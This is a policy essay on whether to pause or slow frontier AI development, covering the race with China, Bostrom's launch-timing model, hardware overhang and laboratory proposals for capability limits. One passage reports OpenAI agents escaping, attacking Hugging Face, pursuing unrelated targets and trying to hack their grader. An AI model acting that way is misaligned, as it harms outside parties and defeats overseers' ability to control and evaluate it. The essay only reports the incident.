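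The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that China could take over the present lead largely overnight by stealing a model's weights. American laboratories are not on course to stop a determined state from committing such a theft.

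A rival that believed the leader would gain a decisive advantage would also have to act before the leader finished. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war over AI, since both have nuclear weapons, an attack might not destroy the other's programme, and many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as much. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting.

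AI power is also hard to measure. Each side can photograph the other's missile silos, but neither can be sure how good the other's best model is or whether its own networks are secure, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that feared losing its deterrent might hand launch decisions to machines, a step with a precedent in the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system.

None of this disproves the premise that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues concede that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. But the premise is a weaker reason to race than it seems, because the more decisive the advantage would be, the more reason the country falling behind has to fight before its rival gains it.

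### Whether safety rules would cost the lead

Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing AI development would make AI safer and tentatively concludes that the United States could bear the consequences. One method he considers is a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, while they go on selling AI.

His argument relies on America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. Extra computing power speeds up research, but with diminishing returns, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If a safety rule made the American laboratory divert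 half of its research computing to other work, it would still have 1.75 times as much as its competitor and do research about 30% faster.

China might pool its computing power while American companies compete with each other. But if five American companies (an invented number) split the country's total equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China.

Rushing can also cause delays. By Parrack's count, OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. If a slower pace had prevented some of these setbacks, it might have delayed the company little or not at all.

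The weak point in the claim of a race is the assumption that export controls hold. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A sale on that scale would shrink the American lead far more than a requirement to test models before release would.

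People who warn of a closing window often ask for measures that don't involve weakening safety rules. Anthropic writes that the window for locking in a large lead by 2028 "will not necessarily remain open for long". It calls for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in building data centers. The domestic obstacles they list include power grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition.

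If the American lead over China is three to nine months, a halt of a year or more by the United States alone could easily use it up, even if China progressed more slowly without new American models to copy. An advantage in computing power would not help American laboratories that were barred from training models. The claim of a race with China is therefore a serious objection to the unilateral bans that Sanders has proposed, but a weak one to audits, safety tests or modest limits on speed.

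### Whether an American win would be safe

Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is true only if the winner can control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues list loss of control, which doesn't depend on which country comes first, as the third risk of a race, after losing to a rival and starting a war. They cite Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or higher.

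A race makes this risk worse because it leaves less time, money and people for safety research and encourages secrecy, which keeps outsiders from checking the work. The least cautious competitor may also set the pace, because skipping safety work is faster.

Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who have both urged the United States to beat China, gave a similar warning in 2025. They and Dan Hendrycks wrote that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and that if several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

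An official deciding whether to race has to compare how much racing would reduce the risk of a Chinese win with how much it would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose that losing control would be ten times as bad as a Chinese win. A policy that makes a Chinese win 10 percentage points less likely is worthwhile only if it makes losing control less than 1 point more likely. Someone who thinks life under a Chinese-controlled superintelligence would be nearly as bad as extinction would accept a much larger increase in the risk of losing control. People who argue from the race seldom estimate either change in risk.

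Even an AI that did exactly what its American owners wanted could be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship last indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, but they point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States. The fear of Chinese rule has a solid basis, since China's government already uses AI for censorship. This supports keeping superintelligence out of Beijing's hands, but it doesn't show that anyone else can be trusted with it.

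A country doesn't have to win the race to do some of the work that would make winning safer. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been an American disaster too. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods of controlling AI for the same reason. Sharing would be harder this time because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably could also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful.

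## The argument that delay costs lives

Someone who doesn't believe there is a race with China can still object that a pause would harm the sick. About 170,000 people die every day. If better AI would cure what kills them, then people who could have been saved die during every month of delay.

Andreessen (2023) makes one of the harshest versions of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, but he doesn't estimate how many deaths AI would prevent, or when. Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and pointed out that AI could also end lives.

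Effective accelerationists (e/acc) also want AI built as fast as possible, but for a different reason. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), an early statement of their beliefs, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours matter that is good at capturing energy, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilisations. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so machines could do this instead. One reader answered with a story about a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe would rather recycle her nutrients. The reply is fair, because someone who would be content for machines to replace us can't easily argue for speed on behalf of sick people.

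Dario Amodei's father, Riccardo, died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a breakthrough had turned it from 50% fatal to 95% curable, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Amodei switched from physics to biology after the death, and later to AI because he thought biology was too complex for human researchers alone. He told the interviewer that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. A year later, he wrote an essay that did ask the industry to slow down, but also said, "I feel the urgency personally."

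### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two different answers to whether speed or safety matters more, because he counted different people each time.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, even though delay also loses lives. Our supercluster has about 10^13 stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

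The answer changes under a person-affecting view, which considers only people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. On this view, failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody, and settling the galaxy does little for people alive today if they die of old age first. Bostrom wrote that someone who holds this view should emphasise speed, and would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

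*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that the 2003 argument was about risks that would end all intelligent life, as a huge asteroid might, while an AI that killed everyone could still settle the galaxy. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so the objection works only if the AI's civilisation would be worth having, and nobody knows whether it would.

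### Bostrom's model of the timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the person-affecting side of the argument. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who could die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching whenever

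(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone would trade 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400 years. Bostrom accepts that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. In later versions, he values each extra year less the more years a person already has.

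He also lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance, *m* a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and *n* the yearly chance after a successful one. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date then amounts to waiting as long as

*r* × *P* + *n* > *m* × (1 − *P*)

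The left side is the safety gained by waiting, plus a small term for the life people enjoy in the meantime. The right side is the chance of dying while waiting for a launch that would have gone well. Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *n* at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (an *r* of about 0.105), people should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to about 19%.

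*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
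| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the risk starts high and safety work lowers it slowly. If the work is fast, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves nothing, people die waiting for no benefit.

But a death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average, is much too high for short delays. It implies over 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million, about 0.75% of the world's population. The real rate is lower at first because most people alive are still fairly young. With 0.75% in the formula, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, that takes about a decade instead of eight months.

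The results also depend on how much people value distant years. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. In the table, the best choice is to launch immediately, but if people discount the future by 3% a year, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. When safety work halves the risk every year, these changes matter much less, and the best wait stays between three and four years.

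Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version of his model in which safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that, before progress slows. The best time to pause is during this burst, usually for a few months to a few years. In many cases he would also hurry through the years before it. This advice depends on the assumed burst, which nobody has been able to observe. In another version, researchers test the system as they go, and the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

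Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered. A commenter in that discussion expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström took it as an argument for acceleration, and his *Full speed ahead* calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so the model implies that he should favor an early launch more than the average person.

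### What a year's delay has to achieve

A rougher calculation doesn't need anyone to live 1,400 years. About 62 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.3 billion. Suppose AI would have prevented all of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 62 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.3 billion. The delay breaks even for people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by

62 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points

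If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300.

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk to 9.25%, even if AI would have saved everyone who died that year. Someone who puts it at 1% should accept the delay only if it removes three-quarters of the risk. If a delay doesn't lower the risk, people whom AI might have saved die without any benefit in return.

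The same arithmetic is a problem for Andreessen, because if slowing AI down is a form of murder, so is speeding it up carelessly. Getting AI a year sooner would save at most 62 million people, but if it also raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would kill 83 million in expectation.

Counting deaths also gives a 90-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. Suppose AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, and each person it saved lived another ten years (an invented figure). The average person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then lower the break-even point from 0.75 points to about 0.19.

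Counting people who aren't born yet also lowers it. The third row below adds the roughly 12 billion people likely to be born in the next century.

| Whose lives count | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | All | 0.75 points |
| People now alive | A tenth | 0.075 points |
| People now alive and those born in the next century | All | 0.3 points |
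| Everyone who could ever live (Bostrom's 2003 estimate) | Makes no difference | Less than a ten-millionth of a point |

This large disagreement is about ethics, so no experiment on AI could settle it. Governments rarely give the far future much weight. But as the commenter on Bostrom's paper objected, living people care about their children and the survival of the world, so counting only their own remaining years leaves out much of what they want.

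### How many deaths AI would prevent

Amodei makes the fullest case for a medical revolution in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few talented people make most of these discoveries, and often could have made them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

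Amodei infers that the shortage is mainly of talent. He thinks powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists what Amodei expects, including treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

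In 2024 Amodei predicted the cures within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. In his September 2026 essay, he predicts them within the next 5 to 10 years. The two forecasts agree only if powerful AI is already here or very close. If it arrives in 2032, the 2024 forecast puts the cures between 2037 and 2042.

New drugs also have to go through clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. A reader of Asimov Press argued that slow trials matter little if AI compresses a century of science, and cited John von Neumann as an example. Von Neumann discovered no drugs but helped invent the computers that later drug researchers relied on, though their drugs came decades after the computers.

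Delaying AI can be just as deadly even if trials are slow. If every cure takes five years to test and deliver, getting AI a year later pushes each cure back by a year, and people still die in that extra year. The delay causes fewer deaths only if trials are the bottleneck. If AI has already designed more good drugs than hospitals can test, another year's worth of designs would have to wait for testing.

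Delivery is a bigger problem for the argument. Amodei admits that many existing treatments still haven't reached everyone, and that he is less confident AI can fix poverty than that it can invent cures. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. People in sub-Saharan Africa who die of diseases that doctors can already cure aren't dying for lack of better AI. A century of ordinary medical progress wouldn't prevent every death either. World life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, and people still died of old age. The break-even figure of 0.75 points is therefore a ceiling, because it assumes AI can stop ageing and reach everyone. The figure that assumes AI prevents a tenth of deaths is probably more realistic for the first few years.

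A pause also wouldn't stop all medical AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is a specialised tool, and most research of that kind could have continued under the 2023 pause letter. Amodei argues that the large gains need a "virtual biologist" that can design and direct experiments, which takes general ability. That seems plausible, but laboratories could keep using today's general models during a pause, so the only deaths attributable to the pause would be those that stronger models would have prevented and current ones can't. Sanders's data-center bill is harder to defend on this point because it would also limit the computing power available to medical AI.

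Specialised tools could even strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then spend 50 years making superintelligence safe and face a lower risk of death than they would in ten years of waiting today. Someone who wants a long pause therefore has a good reason to fund medical research.

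### A deadline for each person

In this argument, each person's deadline is their own death, whereas pause advocates and China hawks describe windows that would close for everyone at once. About two people die every second. Riccardo Amodei died in 2006, and four years later other people with the same illness had a good chance of a cure. With no common deadline, the argument can't fail because a date has passed, and it is never too late to save the people who are still alive.

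People therefore have different interests in when AI arrives. If safety work again removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk of extinction falls to about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to about 13%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. An ageing executive might thus have a private reason to hurry. Bostrom worries about the opposite case, in which the people in charge are never very old or ill, and each new group finds its own reasons to put off the launch.

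If *D* is the loss from deaths that a month's delay in AI would cause, the test for when deliberation pays becomes

*G* > *p* × *L* + *D*

If laboratories stop work during that month, *D* could be as high as 5 million lives, or about 500,000 if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. *D* is zero if they keep working while Congress holds hearings, so Andreessen's argument is a reason not to halt development but not a reason to skip the hearings. Because the deaths add up steadily, a two-month halt would lose about twice as many lives as a one-month halt, and there is no date after which the rest of the benefit disappears.

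## The argument that building now is safer than building later

People who count the deaths a pause would cause usually grant that waiting could make AI safer. Some AI developers have argued instead that powerful AI is less dangerous if it arrives early and improves gradually, so a long delay would increase the risk as well as postpone cures.

Sam Altman gave the best-known version in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement OpenAI published in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. He distinguished when AGI arrives from how fast AI improves afterwards, which researchers call takeoff. He preferred AGI soon, followed by a slow takeoff. In a passage that Lovely quotes in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, Altman wrote that shorter timelines seem "more amenable to coordination" and that they make a slow takeoff more likely.

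Altman didn't explain his point about coordination, which Lovely calls "far from obvious". His point would make sense if only a few companies could build AGI early on, since a few can agree more easily than many.

The argument that takeoff would be slower if AGI came sooner depends on computing power. If chips are still scarce when AGI arrives, the first system may need a large share of the world's supply just to run, so its developer couldn't quickly make thousands of copies or train a much larger successor, as it could if chips were plentiful. Researchers call a reserve of unused computing power an overhang.

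If AGI arrives early, researchers have less total time to prepare for superintelligence but more time with advanced systems to study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI could come in 5 years with a takeoff lasting 3, or in 15 years with a takeoff lasting 1. Researchers would have 8 years to prepare on the early path and 16 on the late one. The early path is better only if a year of research with AGI available is worth more than five years of research without it.

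### What a pause would leave unused

The same reasoning applies to a pause. If available computing power grows fourfold a year and training stops for two years, the first run afterwards can use 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as the last run before the pause. Developers who had never stopped would have reached the same scale by then, but they would probably have trained a model with four times the computing power along the way. The pause removes that intermediate model, in which researchers might have noticed new dangers while the dangers were still small. Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If they tripled what each chip could achieve every year (an invented rate), the first run after the pause would be equivalent to one with 144 times the computing power of the last run before it.

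Fourfold growth is a reasonable assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power that developers use to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold. Leading laboratories have been taking a growing share of the chips, which can't go on indefinitely, so chip sales are probably the better guide to growth during a long pause.

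| Computing power during the pause | Yearly growth | First run after six months, compared with the last before | First run after two years, compared with the last before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as in the example | 4 times | 2 times as large | 16 times as large |
| Grows like frontier training runs | 5 times | 2.2 times as large | 25 times as large |
| Grows like chip sales | 2.5 times | 1.6 times as large | 6.3 times as large |
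| Grows slowly because investment falls (invented rate) | 1.5 times | 1.2 times as large | 2.3 times as large |
| Stays fixed because the pause covers chips too | None | The same size | The same size |

The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left room for the largest training runs to about double in size afterward. This is a modest jump in an industry where such runs grow fivefold a year, so the overhang argument was never strong against that pause, though it is much stronger against a halt of several years.

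### When the jump shrinks

A sixteenfold jump requires chip production and data-center construction to continue as normal. Governments could pause those too. Sanders's data-center bill would do part of this by leaving companies with nowhere new to put chips.

Even a pause on training alone would probably slow the growth of computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used in training has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because companies spent more and partly because hardware improved. Investors pay for larger runs because they expect larger models to earn more, and a long halt would weaken that expectation but not remove it. Companies also buy chips to serve the users of existing models, and they have far more users now than in 2023.

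Progress in algorithms might also stall, since researchers make many improvements by training large models and seeing what fails. A stall is less likely than in 2023, because AI models now do some of the research, and a ban on training new models wouldn't stop the existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict both computing power and research on algorithms, because limiting only one would let AI improve through the other. It adds that if AI could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would require more invasive measures.

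Regulators could also end a pause in stages. If they let the largest permitted training run double every three months, developers would need a year to reach sixteen times the old size, with room for three intermediate models. The danger is greatest if a new government repeals the pause or a treaty breaks down, leaving nobody to enforce the stages.

A treaty may become easier to break the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which computing power keeps growing. At the start, catching up would take 12 months, but after two years of full compliance it would take less than six months. Inspectors would then have about half as long to detect cheating.

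A faster restart can also reduce some of the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of improving quickly from the danger of spending time at a level where AI can already do serious harm. If the second danger is *w* per month, a pause of *d* months in which researchers learn nothing adds *d* × *w* of risk. But a laboratory that resumes with more computing power spends less time at each later level, which lowers the risk there. In the model's example, these effects cancel out for a pause that starts 12.8 months in, and a later pause raises the risk. Pausing could be riskier if doubling the speed of improvement more than doubled the danger, which is what worries people who fear an overhang.

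### Whether hurrying keeps takeoff slow

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that building AI early would prevent a sudden takeoff. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book, they argue that even if an AI first needed much of the world's computing power, it might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand superhuman AIs run instead, each thinking thousands of times faster than a person. A modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there should be plenty of room to make AI more efficient. And if training requires that many chips, the developer can use them to run many copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

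Racing to build AGI while chips are scarce also helps to increase the supply of chips. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year since February 2023, companies would now be buying about thirty times as much computing power each quarter as they did then. The success of AI products, including OpenAI's, drove much of the demand for chips.

In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely predicted that he wouldn't get it, but pointed out that even 1% of the sum would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment. Altman's 2023 argument was about how much computing power would exist when AGI arrived, and his plan would have increased that amount. This is true even if, as he could reply, chips in constant use don't form an overhang.

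### Learning from systems in use

OpenAI also argued in 2023 that people learn to make AI safe by using it. The company wanted to release weaker systems first, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, so it had treated its early models with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It came to expect a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and to believe that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it would learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

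In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz answers that AI has already made several sudden leaps and will make more. He expects many current trends in AI behavior to reverse in sufficiently capable systems. OpenAI grants that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

Even if progress is continuous, learning by deployment is a reason to use AI widely, not necessarily to train stronger AI soon. During a pause on training, people could keep using existing models and finding their faults. They would learn less each month, and eventually they would need a stronger model to learn much more. The argument therefore supports training a stronger model at that point, which may be later than a company facing competitors would choose.

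### Careful builders at the frontier

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published two weeks before the pause letter, gives another reason to build. Anthropic expected many of the worst problems to appear only in systems close to human ability. It also thought some safety methods worked only on large models, and that nobody could produce convincing evidence of danger without such models to test. It concluded that a company that cares about safety should work at the frontier, or its research would come too late to matter.

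Anthropic admitted that its research might speed up the technology it feared. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between it and public systems had narrowed. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control AI much smarter than people, and promised in that case to "sound the alarm". This promise is hard to keep in time because, as Anthropic wrote, the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

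Amodei believes a careful company also improves its competitors. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

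Critics distrust the conclusion because it is so convenient for the companies. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's document, quotes a critic at Lightcone, an organisation that supports AI safety work, who summed up the plan as being "the good guys" and taking more care than others when AI gets dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's statement to a hypothetical one from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

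A convenient argument can still be correct, so a better test is whether the companies act on it when doing so hurts their business. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never delivered. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Anthropic held back its first model, and OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Given this mixed record, a government would be unwise to rely on the companies alone to be careful.

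### What to do with the extra time

Amodei asked what anyone would have done with the extra time from the six-month pause proposed in 2023. His question follows from the view that safety research needs capable models. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers learned a tenth as much from a month of studying 2023's models as they would from a month with today's. They would then have learned as much during the six-month pause as they would in about 18 days of a pause now.

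In September 2026, Amodei explained why his answer had changed. He said the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. The 2026 models could do all this, and he called them an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research. He also thought there was less time left, because AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer.

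The other event that persuaded him was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them.

The incident partly supports the argument for building gradually, because it revealed a serious problem while the agents were too weak to do great damage. But that argument depends on progress being gradual. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, researchers will have less time to learn from each model before the next one replaces it.

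In his question, Amodei also treats technical research as the main use of a pause, but the signers' work on rules and audits could have started without a strong model to study. Waiting for models worth studying is also risky, because the abilities that make them informative make them dangerous.

### From early building to limits

In OpenAI's 2023 statement, Altman wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", and that it might become important to limit how fast they increased the computing power for new models. He didn't say how anyone would recognise such a juncture.

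By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders thought one was close. The company said it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

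OpenAI called that month for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". It also cited what its president, Greg Brockman, calls a "defenders window", a limited period when frontier AI can help defenders. It expected other developers' models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. OpenAI was still arguing that time was limited, but now partly in support of common restraints.

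In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores although they would help competitors. He wrote that the "urgency" of shared safety measures outweighed this concern, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

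A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but would let developers pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

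Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if developers would really stop when they could no longer monitor their models. But each company has a commercial reason to judge its own monitoring good enough, so the limit would have little effect unless someone outside the company made that judgment.

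Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. The exchange resembles Amodei's Race to the Top, though this time OpenAI went first. Kaplan also warned that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. In that later training stage, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A laboratory that had reached the limit could put its spare computing power into that stage.

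A limit on perplexity could also create the overhang that Altman warned about in 2023. Laboratories that reached the limit would probably keep buying chips and improving algorithms, and could then advance suddenly when it was loosened. Loosening the limit in small steps would reduce this danger, provided someone had the power to enforce each step.

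## Proposals to stay ahead of China and then slow down

Limits like the ones OpenAI proposed would bind only the companies that accept them, and Chinese companies might refuse. This is a problem for people who think there is limited time both to keep China from taking the lead and to keep anyone from building an AI that nobody can control. Several of them have proposed getting well ahead of China and then giving up part of that lead to work on safety.

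### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China keeps advancing at its usual pace. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in six months. If they go on at half speed, the lead lasts 12 months, but they make six months' progress in that time, so they have again gained only six months for safety work. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 24 months and they make 18 months' progress, which comes to the same thing. A country that slows down alone can delay its own AI by the length of its lead and no more, and by less if it wants to finish ahead:

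longest delay = lead − margin to keep

With a lead of three to nine months, the United States could delay for zero to six months and still keep a three-month margin.

A slowdown could last longer than the American lead for two reasons. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too. If their pace halved (an invented figure), a six-month lead would allow a 12-month halt. American laboratories may also be able to advance faster than Chinese ones. Parrack estimated that they could go 1.9 times as fast at equal capability because they have more computing power. If so, they could slow to China's pace, taking nearly two years to do what they would otherwise do in one, without losing any of their lead. But published comparisons don't show their lead growing that quickly, perhaps because copying helps Chinese companies keep up.

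### Winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early and forceful version of the plan in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays he published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him. He expected AGI around 2027 and thought it would then automate AI research, compressing about ten years of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to deal with safety problems during that year, while a two-month lead would leave no slack to do so. To get the longer lead, he wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets far better and build their giant data centers in the United States. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

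Aschenbrenner also wanted a deal with China, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. Under the deal, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI, because it would have no better option.

The plan requires a lead of about two years, and the United States has less than one. Most of the caution would also come at the end. By Aschenbrenner's own forecast, AI would then be improving ten times as fast as before, so a month's delay would mean giving up most of a year's progress at the earlier pace. Officials would have to accept that delay while believing that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead.

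In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which forecast a medical revolution, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

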